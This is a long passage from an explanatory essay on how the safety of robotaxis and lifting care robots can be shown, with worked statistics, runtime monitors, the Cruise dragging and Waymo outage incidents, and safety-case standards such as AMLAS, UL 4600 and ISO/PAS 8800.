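With *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and ε a tenth of that, an engineer who starts with 50% confidence needs 300 million miles to reach 95%. An engineer who starts at 10% needs 524 million, and one who starts at 90% needs 76 million. An engineer who starts at 95% needs no miles, so a regulator should carefully examine the basis for the starting figure.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a way to estimate the probability that a learned classifier will misclassify an input chosen at random from real use. They estimate how often the classifier is wrong in small regions around possible inputs, and weight each region by how often real use falls there. The weights are hard to set because they depend on how people will use the system, and nobody has good figures for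 rare conditions.

### Counting transfers

A maker of lifting robots would need about 3 million transfers without an injury to show, with 95% confidence, that its robots cause fewer than one injury per million transfers. A hundred robots in care homes, each doing 40 transfers a day, would take 750 days. In private homes, where a robot might do six a day, the same number of robots would take nearly 14 years. If one injury occurred, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate would be about 4.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of transfers, and the maker would need 4.7 million transfers.

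The test could also miss injuries. A robotaxi's sensors record a collision and NHTSA requires a report, but a bruise may not appear until the day after a transfer, and a resident with dementia may not be able to say how she got it. If staff notice only half of all injuries, 3 million transfers with no recorded injury support a claim of at most two injuries per million transfers, instead of at most one.

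It is also unclear what the robot's rate should be compared with, because there seems to be no good published rate of injury to residents per assisted transfer. Laurence Rubenstein and colleagues estimated in 1994 that nursing homes have about 1.5 falls per bed per year, but that includes falls when nobody was helping. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts injuries to staff, not residents. In 2010, nursing aides and similar workers had 249 muscle and joint injuries involving time off work per 10,000 full-time workers, over seven times the average for all jobs. If each worker did 20 transfers on each of 230 working days, and transfers caused all the injuries, that would be roughly five injuries per million transfers.

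A care home could set a benchmark by counting transfers and injuries for a year before any robot arrives. It would also need to record how frail each resident is, because staff will probably give the robot the easiest cases first. If carers moved the residents with brittle bones themselves, the robot could have half the carers' injury rate while handling people less safely. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for location to avoid a similar error.

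### A false alarm every day

Fall detectors face the opposite problem, because the events that cause errors are very common. Suppose, for illustration, that a person makes 200 movements a day that resemble a fall, such as dropping into an armchair or kneeling to reach a cupboard, and the detector ignores 99.5% of them. It will raise one false alarm a day. If the person really falls twice a year, then even if the detector catches both falls, only 2 of its 367 alarms that year will be real. To bring false alarms down to one a month, it would have to ignore 99.98% of those movements.

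The Hobbit robots raised more than one false alarm a day on average, though not all came from the fall detector. A relative who gets a false alarm every day will soon respond more slowly.

The rate of missed falls is harder to measure. To show that a detector catches at least 95% of falls, a maker needs about 60 real falls without a miss. At two falls per person per year, that takes 30 person-years of monitoring. Someone must also identify every fall without relying on the detector.

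Most developers have avoided this by asking volunteers to fall on purpose. The volunteers are usually young, know what is about to happen and land on a mat. An old person may slide slowly off the edge of a bed or clutch at a table on the way down. In 2012 Fabio Bagalà and colleagues tested 13 published detection methods on 29 real falls recorded by worn motion sensors. On average, the methods detected 57% of the falls, far fewer than tests on acted falls had suggested. In one-day recordings from three people, they raised between 3 and 85 false alarms.

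Training fall detectors on real falls helps. Luca Palmerini and colleagues (2020) used 143 real falls and detected more than 80% of them, but with about one false alarm every two hours. Clara Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues (2021) monitored 25 people with multiple sclerosis, who fall often, for eight weeks at home. Their system detected 92% of 54 falls, with 0.65 false alarms a day. With so few falls, the true detection rate could be between about 82% and 98%.

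How useful such a system is depends on who wears it. The people in that study each fell about 14 times a year, so roughly one alarm in 19 would be real. For someone who falls twice a year, about one in 130 would be. A mobile robot could reduce false alarms by going to look and asking whether the person is all right before it calls anyone. Its maker would then have to measure how well the whole sequence works, including how often the robot wrongly decides that nothing has happened.

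### Simulated miles

Simulation lets developers stage dangerous events as often as they like. Most driving is uneventful, so a simulator can skip it and concentrate on moments when other road users do something risky, then correct the result for how rare those moments are. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a machine-learning version of this technique made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

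Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous scenarios. The result shows that an outside body can expose a poor system quickly and without hurting anyone, though it is not evidence about commercial robotaxis. Showing that a system performs well takes much longer and depends much more on the simulator's accuracy.

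Waymo used simulation to study deaths before its cars had driven enough miles to count them. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Part of the first result is almost automatic, since a car that doesn't speed or run red lights won't start that kind of crash. The simulations also included only crashes that humans had caused, so they could not reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

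More simulated miles reduce the effect of chance but not the simulator's errors. If simulated rain never blinds a camera, a billion simulated miles in the rain will repeat that error. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* therefore requires manufacturers that rely on simulation to demonstrate its credibility, including its accuracy and fitness for purpose. The most convincing check is to use the simulator to predict the results of track tests before running them. If 60 predictions are all correct, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the simulator's error rate, though only for scenarios like those 60. Engineers can also check parts of the simulator separately, for example by comparing simulated and real braking distances on wet asphalt.

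Simulations of care robots can be checked against less real-world data than simulations of robotaxis. Engineers can skid a car to measure how its tyres grip the road, but they may not drop an older person to study how people fall. They can measure forces with crash-test dummies and mannequins, and volunteers can report discomfort, though the volunteers are rarely as frail as the people the robot is for. Acted falls are also simulations, and Bagalà's 29 real falls were enough to show how far relying on them had misled developers. A maker that simulates transfers could make a similar check by predicting the pressure on a volunteer's back and thighs during each lift and then measuring it.

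## Recognising trouble during operation and reaching a safe state

Because rare events have a heavy tail, a machine in service will eventually meet a condition that nobody listed or tested. It then has to detect that something is wrong and do something less dangerous than carrying on. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi failed to detect the problem it faced. Hundreds of Waymo cars did detect a problem in 2025, but their response blocked streets across San Francisco.

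### Monitors

A runtime monitor is a program that checks for signs that the main system is no longer reliable. The kind that needs the least computation uses the confidence score that a classifier already produces. Suppose a network is trained to recognise only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and gives a deer raw scores of 8, 2 and 1. The usual formula, softmax, turns the first score into a confidence of e⁸/(e⁸ + e² + e¹), so the network classifies the deer as a vehicle with 99.7% confidence. The three confidences always add up to 100%, so the network cannot assign any confidence to "none of these".

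Novelty detection, or out-of-distribution detection, is meant to fill this gap by estimating how much an input differs from the training data. The 2023 version of OpenOOD, a public benchmark, measured how often a detector gives an unfamiliar image a higher novelty score than a familiar one. Guessing would achieve 50%. When the unfamiliar images looked very different from the training images, plain confidence scores achieved about 85% and the better methods about 96%. When they looked similar, the figures fell to about 76% and 78%, and a 2024 method called SCALE later reached about 81%. The test with similar images is closer to what a robotaxi needs, because a woman pushing a bicycle looks a lot like a cyclist.

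Even a far better detector would raise many false alarms. If it checks the scene once a second and wrongly reports trouble once in 10,000 checks, each car will have a false alarm about every three hours, and a fleet of 1,000 will have 360 an hour. Novelty is also a poor guide to danger. A detector that looks for novelty could flag a harmless bus because its colours are new, yet miss a child running into the road because the scene is familiar.

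The system can also check its sensors against one another. If the lidar detects an obstacle where the camera shows an empty road, the car can slow down without working out which is right. This doesn't help if heavy spray makes both fail.

Other monitors apply fixed rules. One might stop the car if a wheel turns much faster than the rest. Another might compare the weather, place and time with the limits in the ODD. In Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI fails to deliver?*, any mismatch counts as leaving the ODD and triggers a fallback. These rules are easy to verify, but they work only for what the machine can measure, which excludes black ice and a resident's failing memory.

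A "perception contract" connects such rules to a proof. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes the method, developed by Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois. They assume that the vehicle would be safe if its perception were perfect, then work out how much error the perception system introduces. If that error stays within a specified band, they can prove that the vehicle is safe. Similarly, a driver whose speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by staying 5 mph below the limit. The error band depends on conditions such as fog and glare, so a monitor still has to detect conditions beyond those the engineers measured. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing, which planned to test the method, warns that "most errors happen when we do things that we think we know".

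### Why no detector can promise to catch every surprise

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) examined whether a program can learn to detect novelty, meaning that it gets reliably close to the best possible detector as it sees more examples. They found a condition that any learnable problem must meet, and proved that in several settings no learning method can succeed.

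Suppose a robot learns from pictures of residents sitting, standing and sleeping. In one home, the only unfamiliar sight it will encounter is someone lying on the floor. In another, it is someone in bed who has stopped breathing and looks almost exactly like a sleeper. The training pictures are the same for both homes, so they cannot show which detector to build. A detector that raises the alarm for motionless people in bed would be useful in the second home but would raise false alarms every night in the first.

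Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They note that detection works reasonably well in practice, and show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. The weaker definition lets the number of examples needed depend on the problem, instead of requiring one number that is enough for every problem of a given type. The result helps research more than it helps a guarantee, because a developer who doesn't know which unexpected conditions will arise can't tell whether they have collected enough examples.

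A maker can measure how well a monitor detects unexpected conditions withheld from training, and may find the monitor worth using. But to claim that it detects every unexpected condition, the maker would have to assume something about what those conditions look like. The maker would then need a list of conditions again, which the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The minimal risk condition

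When a monitor finds a problem, a car with a human driver can hand over control, but a robotaxi has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, usually by parking.

How a robotaxi stops depends on which of its systems still work. Cruise, which General Motors owned, used five levels of degradation. At the first, a harmless fault could wait until the end of the day. At the third, the car pulled over. At the fifth, it had lost its main driving functions and braked to a stop in its lane.

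Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a "minimal risk condition" need not be the lowest-risk option available. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has campaigned for years to add a minimum standard to the concept. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a system that just pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in the class of systems that still need a person to take over.

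### The Cruise dragging

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet while moving to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

At about 9:29 pm, the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. While she was in the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the robotaxi arrived. She left the lane, but oncoming traffic then made her stop in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, threw her into the robotaxi's path and drove away.

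The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for over half a minute. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not consider collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her, and she landed in the robotaxi's lane when it was 21.5 feet from the point of impact, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculates that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her only if it had commanded braking by that moment. The command came about half a second later, and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

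The car's next action depended on what it had hit and where on the car the impact occurred. Cruise had set the software to treat anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a person, which was a cautious default, but the software was less cautious about the location of the impact. The woman was so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, leaving only a raised leg that pointed towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact allowed the car to move to the outermost lane before stopping.

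The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had a mislabelled lane edge, so the software did not accept the position. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove off again with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. A camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

A simple check on the wheels stopped the car. The woman's body was resisting the car's movement, so the car's left rear wheel turned out of step with the others. The difference built up until it triggered a degraded state, and the car stopped 8.8 seconds after hitting her. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

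Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The wheel check worked because it did not depend on how the software interpreted the scene, though it was meant to find mechanical trouble, so its success here was partly luck. Comparing the camera images with the lidar record might have revealed the error sooner, but only if the software had recognised the legs.

Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already dragging the pedestrian. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them before moving, and suspects that public anger about stalled robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly. A rule to stay still for a minute after such a collision would hardly ever have delayed anyone, since this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles.

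Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "edge case" and kept the fleet running. The next day, staff briefed regulators without mentioning the dragging. They relied on a video to show it, but internet problems interrupted the playback in several meetings. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

### Advice from a distance

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere helps a machine that cannot resolve a situation alone. A Waymo car sends a request, and an agent answers a question or suggests a path. The car can reject the suggestion, and it handles emergencies such as sudden braking by itself. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad.

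In letters released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Tesla says its staff can also drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but its staff have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo says they have never used it outside training.

Remote staff can also introduce errors. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. The seven companies the senator questioned all said their cars would ignore unsafe advice, but all refused to disclose how often staff help the cars. Without that figure, outsiders cannot calculate how many remote staff a fleet needs when demand for help is high.

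### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which created a backlog and added to the congestion.

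According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director testified that the cars had few problems at first. By evening they were meeting more dark junctions and sending more requests, and cars that waited too long for an answer stood still in the road.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The number of cars was probably lower, since Waymo had only about 3,000 in all its cities two months later. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, describes the figure as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and one car could have stopped several times. People had to retrieve vehicles manually in at least 63 cases.

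According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo told a state regulator in January that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". SFCTA counts at least three. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of crews going to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they called its hotline 31 times and that staff in one case waited 53 minutes on hold. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over.

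Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, but it isn't very reassuring. Requesting confirmation was cautious for a single car at a junction, but it became dangerous when so many cars did it at once.

### Three helpers or 333

The number of helpers who are busy at any moment is, on average,

cars × (minutes of help per request ÷ minutes between requests)

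Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each needs one minute of help every five hours. Then 1,000 × 1/300, or about 3 helpers, are busy on average. If the requests are independent, a team of ten will be too small less than 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose that a power cut makes each car request help every three minutes. The fleet then needs 1,000 × 1/3, or about 333 helpers. Ten helpers can answer only ten requests a minute, so each car gets help once every 100 minutes. It drives for about two of those minutes, receives help for one and waits for the other 97.

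This is the same error as assuming that duplicate brakes fail independently. The calculation can be correct for ordinary days and still not show what happens when one cause affects every car. Faster answers help, but perhaps not enough. At ten seconds per request, the 1,000 cars would still keep about 56 people busy. Waymo had roughly 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, and not all of them are trained to answer every type of request.

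Smith adds that a badly managed queue can lengthen delays beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents freed them mattered.

A company could keep 333 helpers on duty, but on ordinary days 330 would have nothing to do. Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests instead. In a wide outage, it can now tell the whole fleet to treat dark signals as four-way stops without asking a helper. This removes the backlog, but it also removes a human check at junctions where something else may be unusual. During the outage, police directed traffic at some junctions by hand. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 over problems that included manually controlled intersections. The recall shows why a dark junction may need more than a four-way-stop rule, though it doesn't establish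 that the new instruction caused any of these problems.

Other events can still stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Fireworks on the Fourth of July are easy to foresee. Koopman, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), says that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake might also bring down the mobile network, and the cars would then receive neither individual answers nor messages sent to the whole fleet.

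### When a care robot must not simply stop

A robot that fetches objects in a flat can usually stop safely, as long as it doesn't block a doorway, but a robot that lifts people often can't. The AIREC robot's stability limits often stopped it while it was lowering a mannequin. This was a nuisance in the laboratory, but it would be an emergency if the robot were holding a frail person.

The least dangerous response depends on how far the transfer has got. The following table is an illustration, not a tested protocol.

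| Stage | Response to a fault | Cost or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Arms in place, her weight still on the bed | Release slowly and withdraw | A few lost minutes |
| Just lifted, bed still below | Lower her back | She may land in an awkward position |
| Between bed and wheelchair | Hold her and call a carer | Pressure, fear, perhaps trouble breathing |
| Just above the wheelchair | Finish lowering, slowly | The robot relies on sensors that may be faulty |

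If a robot develops a fault while holding a person, lowering her is usually best when there is something safe underneath. Lowering her to the floor prevents a fall, but it may leave her cold and in pain, and someone then has to lift her again. Lowering also requires working sensors and motors, which the robot may have lost.

A robot that stops while holding a person can safely keep holding her only for a short time. Clinicians traditionally take about 4 kilopascals as the pressure at which blood stops flowing through the smallest vessels in the skin. A robot that supports a 50 kg woman on two palms presses about six times as hard. If the power fails, spring-loaded brakes can lock the joints so that she doesn't drop, but she then stays suspended until somebody frees her. Ordinary patient hoists have a manual way to lower the person. A robot with dozens of joints is harder to release safely,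 because releasing the joints in the wrong order could tip her out.

Stopping can also be wrong when the robot isn't touching anyone. If it finds a man on the floor and shuts down because the scene is unfamiliar, it leaves him lying there, which is itself dangerous. Deidre Wild and colleagues reported in 1981 that half of the old people who had lain on the floor for an hour or more after a fall died within six months, though many were probably frail already. The robot also can't rely on him to call for help. Jane Fleming and Carol Brayne found in 2008 that most people over 90 who had an alarm and lay on the floor for a long time after a fall had not used it. The robot should therefore keep its wheels still, keep talking to him and keep trying to contact someone, even if this causes some false alarms.

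### A remote operator in the bedroom

A remote helper could look through the robot's cameras and decide whether it should hold its arms still or lower them. It would be better for the helper to choose an action than to steer the arms directly. If the signal takes 150 milliseconds each way and the helper takes a second to react, an arm moving at 10 cm a second travels another 13 cm before a correction arrives. The robot's own controller therefore has to manage the forces.

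Some makers already plan to operate robots remotely in homes. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid, and said its staff could operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned. The company promised that owners would approve each connection, and could make rooms off limits and have people blurred in the video.

These protections suit a healthy owner who wants help with chores, but they may fail in an emergency. An unconscious woman can't approve a connection. She would most want to make the bathroom off limits, but it is also one of the most likely places for a fall, and blurring her body may hide a trapped arm. She could agree in advance to let an operator look if she doesn't answer within a minute. That is reasonable if she understands the agreement, but someone with dementia may not, and her consent doesn't cover a visitor or a roommate.

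A daughter or a familiar nurse may be a more acceptable operator than a stranger in a call centre, but one person can't be available day and night. Operators who serve many homes can provide constant cover, but robots then have to queue for their help. A power cut could cause hundreds of robots to request help from the same few people at once, and some of those robots might be holding someone.

### Keeping a carer in the room

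At present, the main safeguard for physical care is a person nearby. The carer can see that a resident is frightened, press the stop button and take some of the resident's weight. But a carer who has watched a hundred smooth transfers may stop paying attention, as Uber's test driver did in Tempe. She may also be too weak to hold someone the robot is dropping.

Having a carer watch the robot uses up much of the time it was meant to save. Suppose a transfer takes two carers five minutes, which is ten minutes of staff time. A robot that takes eight minutes with one carer watching saves only two. It may still spare carers' backs, which could justify buying it. Letting the carer work elsewhere would save more time, but if something went wrong, the robot would have to hold the resident safely until the carer arrived. If that takes two minutes, the maker has to show that being held for two minutes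 is safe for the frailest person the robot may lift.

A single fault can also stop many robots at once. Suppose a care home has two carers on duty and twelve lifting robots, each of which holds someone for a quarter of the morning. If all the robots stop when the wireless network fails, three residents on average will be left suspended, and the carers can't attend to all of them at once. The maker can reduce the danger by letting each robot finish a transfer without the network. The manager can also allow only two robots to lift at the same time, though some residents will then get up later.

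## Writing and judging the safety case

A rule that at most two robots may lift residents at once protects them only if two carers can free both people in time. Someone has to check and document this, and connect it to the tests of the arms, grip and software. A safety case brings this evidence together for a whole machine, and UN Regulation 185 will require one for automated driving systems.

### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

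A safety case starts with a claim about the whole machine, such as "this robot is acceptably safe for moving residents of this home from bed to wheelchair". Nobody can test a claim that broad, so its writers split it into smaller claims until a test report, a proof or an inspection can support each one. They usually draw the result as a tree.

Splitting a claim into smaller ones needs support too. Suppose a safety case divides "the robot does not drop the resident" into "the motors are strong enough", "the grip holds" and "the brakes lock if the power fails". All three could be true and the robot could still drop the resident if the software let go too early. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, therefore attach a "side claim" to each split, explaining why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one.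 A reviewer can usefully read the side claims first, because if one has a gap, the evidence for the smaller claims is not enough to establish the larger one.

Whoever writes the safety case also needs a rule for what counts as acceptable. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) mentions several that car engineers use. One requires the new system to be at least as good overall as what it replaces. Another requires its risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. A robotaxi fleet that injures far fewer people than human drivers do would pass the first rule, but it could fail the second if driving a little more slowly past schools would prevent more injuries with little effort or expense. A lifting robot can't yet be judged by the first rule, because nobody has a good figure for how often carers injure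 people during transfers.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-known method for arguing that a learned component is safe comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, each of which ends with a piece of the argument:

1. **Scoping.** The team uses the hazard analysis of the whole car to decide what the learned component must do, such as identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. This produces a list of safety requirements for the component. The list can be less demanding if a conventional part provides a backup.
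2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns that list into measurable properties of a model. For example, the model must detect people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose and across a stated range of lighting. Experts or simulations then check that a model with these properties would make the car safe.
3. **Data.** The team specifies what the data must contain and collects three sets, for development, internal testing and final verification. It also keeps a log of its choices and justifies any gaps. For a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, it would look for gaps among 16,856 combinations.
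4. **Learning.** The developers train several models, choose one and record why. This stage produces the model, a development log and the internal test results.
5. **Verification.** People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data the developers have never seen, and may add mathematical proofs. They produce the results and a log showing how they kept the data hidden.
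6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model in the car and tests the two together. It produces the test results and a log of the errors it expects, so that engineers can design the rest of the car to tolerate them.

A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the model fails in bright sunlight, for example, the team may have to collect more sunny images.

In one AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector needs 80% accuracy but can't achieve it on every frame, so the car uses the majority result over several frames. If each frame were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of five frames would be right 94% of the time. But if a dark coat causes an error in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next. The safety case should therefore state independence as a separate claim and give evidence for it.

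AMLAS covers only the learned component and mainly concerns models trained on labelled examples, so it applies less directly to a lifting policy trained by trial and error, like AIREC's. It also assumes that the requirements for the whole system are right and leaves other engineers to justify them. If those requirements omit people pushing bicycles, a team could complete all six stages properly and still build a car that hits someone pushing a bicycle.

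### Where doubt enters the argument

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) examines how a well-organised argument can still be unconvincing. It uses an existing division of doubt into three kinds: doubt about the context, the evidence and the inference linking them. All three affect a claim that a novelty detector makes a car safer. The context is doubtful because nobody can say exactly which inputs count as unfamiliar. The evidence is weak because unfamiliar inputs are rare, so engineers have few real ones to test with. The inference is doubtful because engineers don't know how many of the car's errors unfamiliar inputs cause.

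They also rank uncertainty on four levels, taken from the economist Sheila Dow. The first is chance in the world itself, and the second is the limited confidence that a sample allows. Statistics can handle both. At the third level, relevant evidence may be missing. At the fourth, people don't understand the situation well enough to know which evidence is relevant.

Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated failure rate and the real one the "assurance gap". Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 0.1% of ordinary frames and 10% of frames with low sun. If 1% of the test frames have low sun, the measured rate is about 0.2%. On a street that faces the sunset, 10% of frames might have low sun, and the real rate there would be about 1.1%. Testing ten times as many frames from the same mix would narrow the confidence interval around 0.2% but would not bring the estimate closer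 to 1.1%.

Burton and Herd's remedies are to restrict the conditions of use, keep collecting evidence in service and simplify the task. For example, the task is simpler if the system must detect every obstacle, human or not, because then nobody has to define a pedestrian. They do not offer a formula for combining all the doubts into one number. Such formulas exist, but they need a confidence value for each part of the argument, and these values are partly subjective.

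### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety case of a product that operates without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition, which added lorries. The standard covers topics such as risk analysis, testing, data integrity and the product's life cycle. Its long lists of prompts help authors and assessors notice omissions.

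UL 4600 sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. Conformance therefore tells a city that a robotaxi company has addressed the right topics, but not how safe the car is. It requires a self-audit and an independent assessment. Under the first edition, the assessor could be an employee of the company, as Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports. The second edition revised the section on external and independent assessment, so a city should ask whether the assessor worked for the company.

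ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with AI in cars. It has a chapter on assurance arguments, including how to combine numerical targets with qualitative reasoning, and it calls for re-evaluating the argument periodically after release.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to stop-sign detection. The engineers calculate how reliably the car must detect each sign from the number it may miss per 1,000 miles and the number it will meet. They also consider how many frames the car needs and how far away it must start braking. From this, they require the car to detect the sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

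A second requirement limits false detections to about 1% of frames. At ten frames a second, a detector that just met this limit could report a non-existent stop sign every ten seconds on average. The car is safe only if other software waits until several frames show a sign, so the requirement makes sense only with a claim about that software.

A safety case can also leave out a component that matters. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm warn that engineers often skip components that conventional fault analysis has rated as not safety-critical. In their example, perception software gets a low rating because a human driver remains responsible. But if the software wrongly classifies the road as suitable for hands-off driving, it signals that the driver can let go of the wheel. A care robot's speech recogniser might get a low rating because it is used mainly for conversation,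 even though it also has to recognise "stop, you're hurting me".

ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to series-production road vehicles, according to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body. UL 4600 can cover other machines, but its first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), was not specifically written to include extensive prompts for them. The maker of a care robot would have to write its own prompts about frail skin, dementia and loose rugs.

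### How Waymo decides that a release is safe enough

Waymo runs a readiness review before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the company's twelve criteria. Six concern how the car is likely to behave:

- how well it avoids collisions when other road users create a conflict, compared with a model driver such as NIEON
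- its predicted collision rate at each level of severity, compared with human drivers
- how often it stops improperly, gets stranded or drives too slowly
- whether it obeys the rules of the road
- how it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- how it performs in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often staff discover new ones

The last of these is a sensible response to Koopman's heavy tail. The other six criteria cover analyzing hazards, cybersecurity, checking requirements, investigating bugs, tracking unresolved risks and monitoring cars in service.

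Each method has an owner, who reports on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also attach conditions, such as excluding dense fog, releasing the software to a few cars first, capping the fleet's mileage or allowing more miles in one city than in another.

No criterion automatically outranks the others, though single events have blocked releases in the past. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into one figure, so the board makes a qualitative judgement. The board approves the targets before each review, which should make it harder to relax a target after a disappointing result.

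Outsiders cannot confirm this because the paper omits the targets. Waymo also has not published the reports on each release, the full safety case or the number of releases the board has refused. Some of the evidence comes from earlier versions that Waymo considers similar enough to be relevant, and the public cannot check that judgement either.

Under its published criteria, Waymo grades collision avoidance by groups of scenarios, so a good result in one scenario may offset a bad one in the same group. These tests also start with another road user's mistake, so on their own they would not show whether the car should already have slowed down near a school. Waymo had a criterion for improper stops months before the San Francisco power cut, but its cars still blocked streets that night. Outsiders can't tell whether the board overlooked the possibility of a city-wide outage or considered it and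 accepted the risk.

### Two short arguments

The following arguments are illustrations with invented test results. A real case would contain hundreds of claims like these.

| | Robotaxi | Lifting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | On a dry road, the car has stopped before anyone who steps out from behind a parked van reaches its path | Between bed and wheelchair, the robot never lets the resident slip more than 5 cm |
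| Evidence | Brake tests, 300 track runs with a moving dummy, and a proof that the software obeys a speed rule | Load tests of the motors and brakes, and 3,000 transfers of mannequins |
| Main assumption | Nobody steps out faster than 1.4 m/s | Residents move and slide as mannequins do |
| Strongest objection | Children run | Frightened people struggle, and a tighter grip can injure them |
| What would disprove it | A car that is still moving when a walking person reaches its path | A slip of more than 5 cm |

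The robotaxi's speed rule compares two times. If the van is *g* metres from the car's path, a person walking at 1.4 m/s takes *g*/1.4 seconds to reach it. The car takes 0.2 seconds to start braking and then *v*/7.6 seconds to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second. The claim therefore requires

0.2 + *v*/7.6 ≤ *g*/1.4

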